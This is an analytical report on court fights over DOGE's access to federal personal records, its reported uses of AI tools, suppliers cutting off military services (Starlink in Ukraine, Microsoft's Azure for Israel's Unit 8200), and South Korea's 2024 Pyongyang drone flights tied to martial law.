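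Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary restraining order on 20 March and a preliminary injunction on 17 April. DOGE staff who had passed background checks and completed training could see anonymised records. They had to delete any personally identifiable records they already held, and a general wish to search for fraud or waste would not justify an exception, according to TRT World's *US court limits Musk's DOGE access to critical data*.

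The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, refused on 30 April to suspend the injunction. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE's access exceeded what the SSA allowed "all but the few most experienced and trusted SSA employees", as Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) reports.

The Supreme Court suspended the limits on the DOGE team's access to Social Security Administration (SSA) records on 6 June. Its unsigned order said the SSA could give the team the records "in order for those members to do their work", according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*. SCOTUSblog's *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* reports that three justices would have refused. One of them, Ketanji Brown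 Jackson, objected that the government had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm by waiting.

The stay left the SSA free to share the records for the rest of the appeal, which took another ten months. In August, Hollander told the lawyers that "the horse has left the barn" and paused the case until the appeal was over.

### The corrected record

On 16 January 2026 the government notified Hollander that several parts of its account of DOGE's access had been wrong or incomplete. Swift, a lawyer for the unions, sent the notice to the appeals court five days later (Swift 2026).

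| What the government told the court in March 2025 | What it added in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| The SSA had revoked the DOGE team's access to personal records as of 24 March | One member searched Social Security number records until about 9:30 that morning, and access ended around noon |
| DOGE's central staff had never had access to the SSA's record systems | On 3 March a team member copied a senior DOGE adviser on an email with an encrypted file, which probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people |
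| The SSA had safeguards against connecting private servers to its systems | Team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company, from 7 to 17 March |
| The team's overall goal was to detect fraud, waste and abuse | One member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results |
| The team had access to a stated list of systems | The list had omitted several systems and tools |

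The SSA says that officials believed their statements when they made them, and that some are still accurate. For instance, DOGE's central staff could have received a file drawn from the agency's records without being able to search them. But the agency has not been able to open the file and does not know whether the adviser had the password. It also cannot determine what the team put on Cloudflare or whether the data is still there. Vladeck, a law professor, counted six material misrepresentations, five in statements by SSA officials and one in a Justice Department brief.

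Two team members also gained new access to personal records after the restraining order. The SSA says one never used it. The other had access to a call-centre system from 9 April to 11 June, and the agency does not know whether that person looked at personal data.

Hollander's two orders were in force for eleven weeks in total, according to dates in Democracy Forward's *Motion for Discovery* (2026). They ended most of the team's access, but both the encrypted email and the Cloudflare transfers came before the first order. The unions asked for emergency relief on 7 March, two weeks after they sued and on the day the Cloudflare transfers began. Hollander ruled 13 days later, which is quick for a court, but the transfers had stopped three days before the ruling.

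### Standing without an injunction

On 10 April 2026, all 15 active judges of the Fourth Circuit decided the appeal. Nine held that the unions probably had standing, and nine voted to cancel the injunction, but only three judges were in both majorities.

On standing, Judge Toby Heytens compared the access to intrusion upon seclusion, a long-recognised wrong that covers acts such as opening someone's mail or going through their wallet. The intrusion itself is the injury, even if the intruder tells nobody. He gave the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient has suffered an injury even though the psychiatrist and the janitor work in the same office. On the unions' account, DOGE was in the janitor's position.

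Heytens and two colleagues nevertheless thought the unions had not shown irreparable harm, because the Privacy Act allows damages for wilful violations and a court could eventually order officials to destroy the data. But the Supreme Court held in 2012 that those damages do not cover emotional distress, and an order to destroy data works only if someone knows where all the copies are.

The January notice cast doubt on that. Heytens called the new admissions "alarming" but said the court could review only the evidence Hollander had in April 2025. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, joined by three others, gave most weight to the Supreme Court's stay, which he thought lower courts had to respect at this stage of the same case. Six judges dissented from the decision to cancel the injunction.

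Four days later, Hollander ended the pause and let the unions seek documents and testimony. In the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026), government lawyers argued that the DOGE team no longer existed and the court had nothing left to stop. They added that the unions had sued over access to the data, not its misuse, and that courts normally decide such cases based on the agency's own record.

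The second argument has some force, because the unions' complaint predated most of what they now wanted to investigate. The claim that the team had left was harder for outsiders to check. Hager (2025) found in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that key members had moved into permanent SSA jobs, including its top technology posts. By April 2026 the government was offering sworn statements that every member had left the agency.

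On 26 June, Hollander refused to withdraw the permission. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the investigation would cover allegations that DOGE had flouted her orders. By then, 16 months after the unions sued, no court had issued a final ruling on whether the SSA's original grant of access was lawful.

### Treasury payments and personnel records

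The Treasury runs payment systems that contain Social Security numbers and home addresses. Unions and veterans challenged DOGE's access to records at the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Education Department, and won an injunction in early 2025. On 7 April, a Fourth Circuit panel suspended the injunction. Judge Steven Agee objected that the trial judge had required "nothing more than abstract access to personal information" to establish an injury, Fortune (2025) reports.

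The panel later cancelled the injunction, relying partly on a probability calculation. If plaintiffs have to win on five independent issues and have a 75% chance on each, their chance of winning the case is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In the Social Security case, the full court told trial judges not to do this calculation, because it doubted that they could tell a 75% chance from a 70% one and because legal issues often depend on one another. It also rejected the panel's view of standing.

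These corrections did not save the interim injunction in the Treasury case. The full court refused to rehear the case, and the panel's decision took effect in spring 2026, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026). In July, a judge refused to dismiss a separate suit over Treasury and OPM records, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access*. People whose records are in the payment systems can therefore still pursue a claim.

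In the clearest ruling on lawfulness, Judge Denise Cote in New York held on 20 October 2026 that OPM had violated the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to systems holding personnel files without a demonstrated need. OPM had granted the access largely in case DOGE later needed the data for modernisation. Cote also rejected the argument that DOGE's expiry had ended the dispute, because the US DOGE Service still existed after the temporary organisation expired.

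OPM told Cote that an internal investigation in May and June had found no evidence that anyone from DOGE had copied the plaintiffs' information out of its systems. The finding supports the government's position on misuse, but the agency was investigating itself more than a year after the access. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy, and the workers want her to order the deletion of any extracted data, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

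### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

On 24 January 2025, four days after he created DOGE, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. A law that Congress strengthened in 2022 requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general.

Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were illegal. She refused to reinstate the officials because Trump could then have given the required notice and dismissed them again a month later. Several agencies lost an experienced investigator just as DOGE's teams were arriving, though the timing alone does not show that Trump wanted to protect DOGE from scrutiny.

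In August 2025 Charles Borges, chief data officer of the Social Security Administration (SSA), sent a disclosure to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, which receives complaints from federal whistleblowers. He alleged that DOGE staff had copied Numident, the SSA's master file on everyone who has applied for a Social Security number, to a cloud server outside the usual security controls. According to his disclosure, the agency's chief information officer had written that the business need outweighed the security risk. The SSA replied that it kept the data in a secure environment cut off from the internet and knew of no breach.

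Borges resigned within days. He complained that the SSA could no longer properly oversee who used the copy, and he had no power to shut it down. He did not claim that outsiders had stolen the data. Hollander's injunction no longer barred the disputed copying because the Supreme Court had already suspended her order.

In March 2026 a second whistleblower's allegation became public, that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues at his new employer he had Social Security databases on a thumb drive. The SSA's inspector general reported on the complaint, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*. Wilkinson warned in April that the allegation was unproven and that judges should not lend it credibility before an investigation.

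Legislators had trouble getting basic facts. In January 2026 the SSA assured Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden that its systems and data were secure, and days later the government filed its corrections. FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'* reports that the senators wrote in July that the agency's answers had "either been unresponsive or later disproved by SSA's own admissions". As Democrats in the minority, they could ask for documents but could not compel the SSA to produce them.

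Public-records law may not apply to DOGE. The administration says DOGE is exempt because it only advised the president. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide how much information a watchdog group can obtain to contest that claim, with arguments likely in early 2027. The SSA is subject to the records law, but another group sued it in November, saying the agency had produced nothing in response to requests about DOGE.

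### What DOGE did with AI

The government's corrections describe database searches, file transfers and a data visualisation tool, but do not mention an AI model. Most evidence of AI use concerns other agencies and comes from 2025 reporting by ProPublica, Reuters, the Washington Post and NBC News, and from testimony in a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants.

| Alleged use | Evidence | Response | Status |
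|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel | ProPublica examined the code and interviewed its author | The department said its staff reviewed the decisions | Admitted |
| Screening humanities grants for links to diversity programmes | A DOGE staff member's testimony | The testimony itself confirms the use | Admitted |
| Analysing sensitive Education Department data to find spending cuts | The Washington Post's unnamed sources | The department said nothing inappropriate was happening | Reported |
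| Assessing federal workers' emails about their weekly achievements | NBC News' unnamed sources | Musk said the exercise needed no language model | Reported and denied |
| Searching staff messages at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for hostility to Trump or Musk | Reuters' unnamed sources | The EPA denied using AI in personnel decisions with DOGE | Reported and partly denied |

The contract tool read only the opening pages of each document and valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the tool, told ProPublica that he would not recommend acting on its output without checking it. These mistakes could have harmed veterans who relied on a cancelled service, but nothing suggests that the tool singled out the president's opponents.

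In the humanities case, the staff member gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether they related to diversity, equity and inclusion. This criterion was openly political, since the administration had promised to end such programmes. Elected governments may generally change what they fund, though not by every method or for every reason. The staff member asked about the subject of each grant, not the recipient's political party.

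The alleged monitoring at the EPA would be more serious, because it would have used AI to identify staff by loyalty. Reuters said Trump appointees had told managers about the monitoring, but it could not confirm that the system was in use. The EPA's denial was narrower than the allegation, because an agency can read its employees' messages without using the results to dismiss anyone. Search logs or a purchase order for the software would be much better evidence than either account.

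### Public purpose or political advantage

The administration argues that voters elected a president who promised to cut waste, and that his DOGE appointees could not find fraudulent payments without looking at individual records. The Supreme Court's stay let that work continue. In August 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that DOGE had consistently overstated its savings, according to *Supreme Court will hear DOGE transparency dispute*. That weakens DOGE's claim of success but doesn't show that its aim of cutting waste was insincere.

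Some judges have also doubted whether the stated purpose explains the access. Cote found nothing in the record to support the claim that modernisation had prompted OPM to grant such sweeping access. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that in another case, Judge John Bates said that Medicare patients' records given to DOGE fell outside the purpose set out in Trump's orders. Neither finding shows that officials wanted the records to use against political rivals.

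The Voter Data Agreement comes closest to meeting the test for factional use. In March 2025, a political group asked two members of the DOGE team at the Social Security Administration (SSA) to analyse voter rolls, with the stated aim of finding evidence of fraud and overturning election results in certain states. One member signed the agreement as an SSA employee without going through the agency's data-sharing procedures. In written answers to the Senate Finance Committee, the SSA identified the signatory as its acting chief information officer. In its notice, the agency said it had found no evidence that employees outside the team knew of the agreement.

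The aim was partisan, the agreement lacked the SSA's approval, and the signatory was or later became a senior official. But the agency says it has seen no evidence that its data reached the group, and nothing published shows that anyone higher up ordered the arrangement or that AI was involved. The agency referred the matter to the Office of Special Counsel for possible violations of the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from using their jobs for political activity. The Act's penalties mostly affect employment, so they are a weak deterrent for someone who plans to stay in government only briefly.

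In a larger project, which the president had approved, the administration added Social Security records in 2025 to SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, so that states could look for non-citizens on their voter rolls. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ordered a halt to the expanded system. Sneed (2026) reports in *Judge says Trump can't use Social Security data for voter roll purges* that the judge found officials knew the changes violated privacy law and made them anyway to comply with Trump's executive order on elections. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Sooknanan (2026) described the result as a centralised database of the kind Congress had tried to prevent.

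The administration can point to a legitimate aim, since only citizens may vote in federal elections. The plaintiffs feared that outdated records would wrongly flag citizens as ineligible. To prove factional use, they would also need evidence that officials expected the errors to fall mainly on the other party's voters, or checked some states' rolls more aggressively for that reason. The ruling against SAVE rested on privacy law and did not require such proof. The expanded system compares records across databases, which ordinary software can do without AI.

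## Suppliers that switched services off: Starlink in Ukraine, Microsoft in Israel

Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, so the Pentagon could have kept using Claude despite the company's objections. SpaceX and Microsoft, by contrast, could each stop a foreign army's service remotely. Microsoft confirms that it did this to an Israeli military unit in 2025, and Reuters reports that SpaceX did it to Ukrainian troops in 2022. Neither army is known to have agreed with its supplier on where to resolve disputes over such decisions.

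Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, not an AI system, but drones depend on it. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a London defence think tank, explains in its *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that antennas on sea drones help operators steer the drones and classify targets from video. If an army uses an AI model to find vehicles in drone video sent over Starlink, the model stops receiving video when the connection fails.

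Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025, some from SpaceX and others from donors such as Poland, the United States and Germany. SpaceX can cut off a single terminal or every terminal in an area, even if a donor paid for them.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Two incidents from September 2022 are easy to confuse because in both, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reportedly feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons.

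| | Crimea | Kherson and nearby areas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Musk refused to turn on coverage for an attack on the Russian fleet | Musk reportedly ordered engineers to cut coverage that troops were using |
| Main evidence | Musk's own statements and a biographer's corrected account | Three people familiar with the order, and Ukrainians who lost service |
| Reported effect | Explosive sea drones lost their connection and washed ashore | Troops failed to surround a Russian position |
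| SpaceX's side | Musk admits refusing but denies switching anything off | SpaceX calls the report "inaccurate" and names no error |

Walter Isaacson corrected his account of Starlink coverage near Crimea after publishing it. In his 2023 biography of Musk, he wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that he had turned down an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it to the port of Sevastopol (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson accepted this. In a second clarification, carried by KTVZ, he said he had wrongly thought that the policy of withholding coverage dated from the night of the request. Musk had since told him that the policy was older and that he had only reaffirmed it that night.

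The corrections differ on whether Ukraine had ever had service near the coast. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes Musk as writing, "SpaceX did not deactivate anything." But according to the Washington Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, Musk "had already disabled" coverage there before the attack began. In both versions, coverage was off when the drones approached, and Musk declined to turn it on.

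Musk gave several reasons for refusing. He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", KRDO reports. He also said that Starlink's terms of service ban offensive military use, according to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*, and that US sanctions on Russia barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government permission. SpaceX can waive its own terms, but only the US government can lift a sanction. Musk said he would have turned on the service if President Joe Biden had ordered it, but that no order came. Ukraine might have done better to ask Washington first, but Musk says Ukrainian officials contacted SpaceX in the middle of the night, when the attack was about to start.

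The Kherson incident is more serious, if Reuters is right, because soldiers were already relying on the connection. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the Reuters investigation. Three people said Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One dated the order to 30 September 2022, and the other two remembered only that it was around then. Surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result.

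The three accounts of the order support one another, but all come from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted. The effect at Beryslav is harder to prove than the order, since an encirclement can fail for many reasons, and Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX's denial is too general to test. The company has not published its internal coverage records for that week, which would probably settle most of the questions.

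At the time, Ukrainian troops could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a decision to cut service. Sabotage was plausible because a cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia had disrupted another satellite operator early in the war. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations. Even a court able to hear the case immediately could not have helped them until they knew there was a decision to challenge.

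### The Pentagon's contract and the 2026 list of terminals

SpaceX told the Pentagon in September 2022 that it could not keep paying for Ukraine's service indefinitely. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to prevent some uses, including drone attacks.

The Pentagon confirmed on 1 June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but kept most of the terms secret. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. SpaceX thus gave up some control over how those terminals could be used, and Ukraine could assign them to its most sensitive missions with less fear that the company would object.

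The deal shifted some of Ukraine's dependence from one businessman to the US government, but it did not cover the many thousands of other terminals. As reported, it also gave Ukraine no right of its own to continued service. If SpaceX had cut off a covered terminal, the Pentagon would have had a contract claim as the customer, and Ukraine would have had to persuade the Pentagon to act.

Russian forces also used Starlink, with terminals they obtained through other countries. By January 2026 Ukrainian officials were reporting Starlink terminals on Russian attack drones. Blocking service by area would not have solved this, because both armies use the same airspace near the front line. In early February SpaceX restricted service for fast-moving terminals. Ukraine's defence ministry then drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the others operating in Ukraine. Musk wrote that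 the steps against unauthorised Russian use had worked.

The list gave Ukraine more say over access than the 2023 contract had, because its ministry now decides which terminals to include. But a Ukrainian volunteer unit that forgets to register its terminal loses service, as Russian forces do. SpaceX still controls the service, so the list works for as long as the company chooses to honour it.

### A government as the supplier

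On 28 February 2025 President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued in front of cameras in the Oval Office. Within days the United States paused weapons deliveries, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the US had also paused intelligence sharing. The US government then suspended Ukraine's access to its programme for providing commercial satellite images, including those from the American company Maxar.

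The pause lasted about a week. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed military aid and intelligence sharing. During the pause, France said it was still supplying its own intelligence, but no European country could match the American satellites.

The administration could argue that a government has no duty to share its secrets with other states and may use its aid to press for negotiations to end a war. Meanwhile, Ukrainians had less warning of missile attacks. They had no procedure for contesting the decision without American consent, and it is hard to see what legal duty the United States had broken. Ukraine could only negotiate, and it had to do so while the United States was withholding aid it needed.

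As Maxar's case shows, a state can lose a private supplier's product without any dispute with the supplier. A Ukrainian model that searched satellite images for Russian artillery would have had to use older images until the US government restored access.

### What Unit 8200 kept on Azure

Microsoft's customer, Unit 8200, had more alternatives than Ukraine did. The unit is the Israeli army's signals-intelligence arm, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. It used to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it considered suspects. After its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, Microsoft engineers helped the unit build a separate area on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The unit could then store the calls of millions of people. Several Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

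+972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* on 6 August 2025, as part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The article drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

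Three intelligence sources said that the unit's archive had been used to help plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that the army used the archive to find an excuse when it wanted to arrest someone without good reason.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found the following month, unless the army meant only that Microsoft sold the storage and did not run the project.

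### Microsoft as investigator and judge

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or on the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies provide. Nine days after the August investigation appeared, Microsoft brought in the law firm Covington & Burling, saying the new allegations were more precise.

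On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel.

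The investigators used Microsoft's financial records, documents and messages, and did not open the customer's files. They could see how much storage the ministry bought but not whether it contained telephone calls. A supplier that read an army's files to check for misuse would soon lose its military customers, but without reading them it has to infer a breach from bills and emails or wait for someone else to report it.

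Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in 2026, reports that Covington's final findings were the same. Microsoft also says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Hegseth did not give Anthropic that chance before he designated it. Still, Microsoft wrote the rule, hired the investigators and decided the outcome, and its account mentions no role for the people whose calls the unit recorded.

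Microsoft may also have had trouble learning what its Israeli subsidiary knew. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities. The subsidiary's chief, Alon Haimovich, left in 2026, but Microsoft's published summary does not mention his departure.

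### Where the data could go

Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to the Amazon Web Services cloud platform. CBS News reports that neither the army nor Amazon answered the Guardian's request for comment. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) says Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up the data, and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials have an obvious reason to say this, but nothing published contradicts them.

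The unit could also move the archive back onto its own machines, though sources disagreed about how practical that would be. The project began because military servers supposedly lacked the space, but one person familiar with it said buying servers would have cost much less than moving the data to Microsoft.

Microsoft's decision was also narrow. The employee campaign No Azure for Apartheid told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit". Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied the defence ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes. The cut-off probably interrupted the project, made it more expensive and embarrassed the unit, but there is no good evidence that it ended the surveillance.

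### Employees and the press

Employees had protested for months before Microsoft acted. According to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*, protesters held sit-ins and set up encampments, and Microsoft fired two employees after a protest at its 50th anniversary event in April 2025. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees were eventually fired or arrested. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million of shares, a tiny stake in Microsoft, asked the company to review how it monitored customers' misuse of AI.

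The protests made the subject hard for Microsoft to ignore, but they had also preceded the May review, which found nothing. The Guardian's article in August added specific evidence, and Microsoft disabled the services 50 days later. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that the company could not have obtained without breaking its promises to customers. He attributed that information to sources outside Microsoft, but the reporters had also spoken to people inside the company. Microsoft has since opened an anonymous channel for employees who suspect that someone is misusing its technology, which suggests that it wants to learn of such concerns before the press does.

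### Four substitutes for a venue

Contract terms are the most obvious substitute, but they usually protect the party that drafted them. Starlink's ban on offensive use and Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance both gave the supplier a reason to cut off service. A state with enough bargaining power can negotiate a contract that forbids this. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's contract for Project Nimbus, the government cloud run by Google and Amazon, forbids the companies from cutting off the state even if it breaches their standard terms. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, disagrees, arguing that Google's and Amazon's acceptable-use rules still apply to Nimbus. If the Guardian is right, moving the calls to Amazon might protect them from a decision like Microsoft's.

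Even a firm promise of service only helps if the supplier keeps it. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He later withdrew the threat, but Reuters reports that lawyers at NASA, the US space agency, felt obliged to examine whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. NASA could at least have sued, but a commander outside Beryslav needed a connection that night to complete an encirclement, and damages three years later would not have helped. A better contract would create a venue for such disputes by requiring notice before any cut-off, keeping the service running while an arbitrator with a security clearance heard the case, and allowing a faster procedure in emergencies.

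Switching to a second supplier is faster than going to arbitration. Unit 8200 had another supplier available, but Ukraine in 2022 had nothing comparable to Starlink. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that his country paid about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk later wrote that Starlink would never turn off its terminals, however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine. Replacing Starlink would have been slow in any case, because an alternative satellite network takes years to build. An army that wants a backup also has to pay for it and train with it before the first network fails.

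National ownership would prevent a foreign supplier from switching a system off. The Israel Democracy Institute's article argues for it because a compliance officer abroad could otherwise disable systems for intelligence, command or air-raid warnings. Israel could afford to store its own intelligence, but Ukraine could not have launched thousands of satellites during an invasion. Ownership also gives the state all five powers over the system, which suits an army that fears being cut off but does not protect a Palestinian whose calls it records. If a faction later took over the state, no outside company could refuse to serve it.

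Public pressure requires no contract or legal standing, so it is the only one of these substitutes that Palestinians' supporters could use. It depended on a leak, and it worked on Microsoft because the company sells to the public, employs people who cared about the issue and had published a rule that critics could accuse it of ignoring. Pressure would be less likely to move a company with one dominant owner who enjoys public disputes, and it tends to fade when newspapers stop covering the issue.

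### Is a supplier's exit a useful check?

Berger makes the best case for exit. He argues that an intelligence service that failed to foresee a disaster, as Israel's did before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, will want to collect everything it can. Internal watchdogs and courts tend to allow this in wartime, so a company providing the infrastructure may be the only outsider able to refuse. It does not need legal standing or a judge's permission, and it can act in weeks.

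He also sees dangers in such withdrawals. If Microsoft objects to a surveillance programme, it is unclear why it should withdraw cloud storage but keep selling the spreadsheets that the same officers use. Companies may end programmes that are lawful and justified. Security agencies that fear a sudden cut-off may stop using outside suppliers, which would leave no supplier in a position to refuse. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that human-rights laws in countries such as France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

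Exit also works worst where a check is most needed. A well-funded agency with a backup and a rival supplier loses little when one company leaves, while an invaded country with a single source of communications can lose a battle. Microsoft's decision looked like a modest safeguard, but it used the same power that Musk reportedly used at Kherson, and supporters of one decision often dislike the other. Any defence of exit therefore has to depend on how the supplier withdraws.

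Microsoft investigated before acting, applied a rule it had published, disabled only some services and explained its decision publicly. According to Reuters, Musk cut off troops during an operation without warning, and SpaceX has never explained why. His fear of nuclear war seems to have been sincere, and some senior US officials shared it, so the order is hard to call factional, but it still rested on one man's guess about Russia's intentions. Refusing to extend a service, as Musk did near Crimea, is easier to defend than withdrawing one that soldiers are using, provided that they know where the coverage ends, which the Ukrainians apparently did not.

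A supplier that withdraws carefully can expose a practice and make it harder to continue, which is useful where courts will not examine the practice. But the supplier cannot decide whether the practice is lawful, and its withdrawal does not bind the next supplier. Berger suggests that American legislators consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions, since most of the companies are American. That might restrain an impulsive owner, but it would not reassure Ukraine, which lost its satellite images in March 2025 because the federal government wanted them cut off.

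## South Korea: military drones and the 2024 martial law

The dispute over the drones that South Korea's military flew over Pyongyang in October 2024 took place entirely inside the state, so officers, rather than suppliers, were in a position to refuse. Two courts have found that President Yoon Suk Yeol and his defence minister sent the drones to provoke North Korea and create a reason for martial law. Martial law lets the military take over parts of civilian government in a war or comparable emergency. Yoon declared it on the night of 3 December 2024, and parliament forced him to lift it before morning. He denies that the flights were connected to the declaration, and his lawyers plan to appeal to the Supreme Court.

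### From the president to the drone command

Yoon's government created the Drone Operations Command in September 2023, after North Korean drones entered Seoul-area airspace in 2022. According to The Korea Herald's *Drone command faces disbandment*, the command managed drones and planned operations for the army, navy and air force. It also had its own units, so it could fly missions without borrowing aircraft from another service.

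Investigators alleged that Yoon gave the order, his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, relayed it, and the head of the command, Kim Yong-dae, carried it out. Yeo In-hyung, who ran the military's counterintelligence command, knew of the operation and advised on when to declare martial law, according to 김's *'평양 무인기' 2심서 징역 30년→23년 감형*. Yeo and Kim Yong-hyun had both attended the same high school as Yoon.

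The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who direct South Korea's military operations, advised caution, but the minister went ahead. He did not tell the National Security Office, the president's security advisers. If Yoon approved the flights, as the courts found, this omission excluded officials who might have objected without hiding anything from him.

The special prosecutor's team says the minister prepared the operation in September 2024 and began sending drones in early October, according to 조's *윤석열 전 한국 대통령, ‘평양 무인기’ 항소심서 징역 23년*. On 11 October North Korea accused the South of scattering leaflets over Pyongyang. Eight days later its state news agency published photographs of a crashed drone. VietNamNet's *Cựu Tổng thống Hàn Quốc Yoon Suk-yeol bị cáo buộc 'tiếp tay'* reports that the agency described it as a light aircraft for long-range reconnaissance that belonged to the command. South Korea's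 military would not confirm the claim. At first, the main public evidence of the operation therefore came from North Korea, which South Koreans had good reason to distrust.

The command sent more drones in November. According to Dong-Ilbo's editorial *尹锡悦因“无人机平壤行动”一审获刑30年* (2026), the command had briefed the president's office on the plan directly, outside the military's reporting line. North Korea ordered artillery near the border to prepare to fire, according to the same editorial.

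### The evidence of a political purpose

The most direct evidence of motive came from notes on Yeo's phone. In October 2024 he wrote about the need to create instability or seize an opportunity, and described the goal as routine, low-intensity drone conflict. He listed targets that North Korea could not ignore without losing face, including Pyongyang, two nuclear sites and one of its leader's holiday spots. In another note, written before martial law was declared, he gave priority to arresting people who violated a decree, according to Chosun Online's *内乱特検が「一般利敵罪」で尹錫悦・金竜顕・呂寅兄ら起訴* (2025).

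The courts also relied on how the minister ran the operation. North Korea had been sending balloons full of rubbish across the border for months, and the government said the drones were a response. But the minister kept sending drones when no balloons were coming, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *윤석열 ‘징역 30년’ 중형 선고 이유 보니···“정치적 목적으로 무인기 보내 국민 배반* reports. He also continued after learning of a security problem with the flights.

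According to OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"*, the minister told the Joint Chiefs' head of operations that the next time balloons came, he was to report immediately that military action was necessary, without first informing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officer. The minister may have wanted a faster response, but he was asking for the conclusion before anyone had seen the balloons and preventing the chairman from questioning it.

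Some of the evidence dates from March 2024, when Yoon spoke of emergency powers to Kim Yong-hyun, Yeo and Shin Won-sik, then the defence minister, at a meeting in a government safe house, according to 김 (2026), in *‘평양 무인기 투입’ 尹 징역 30년 선고*. By the autumn Shin was running the National Security Office, which Kim Yong-hyun did not tell about the drones.

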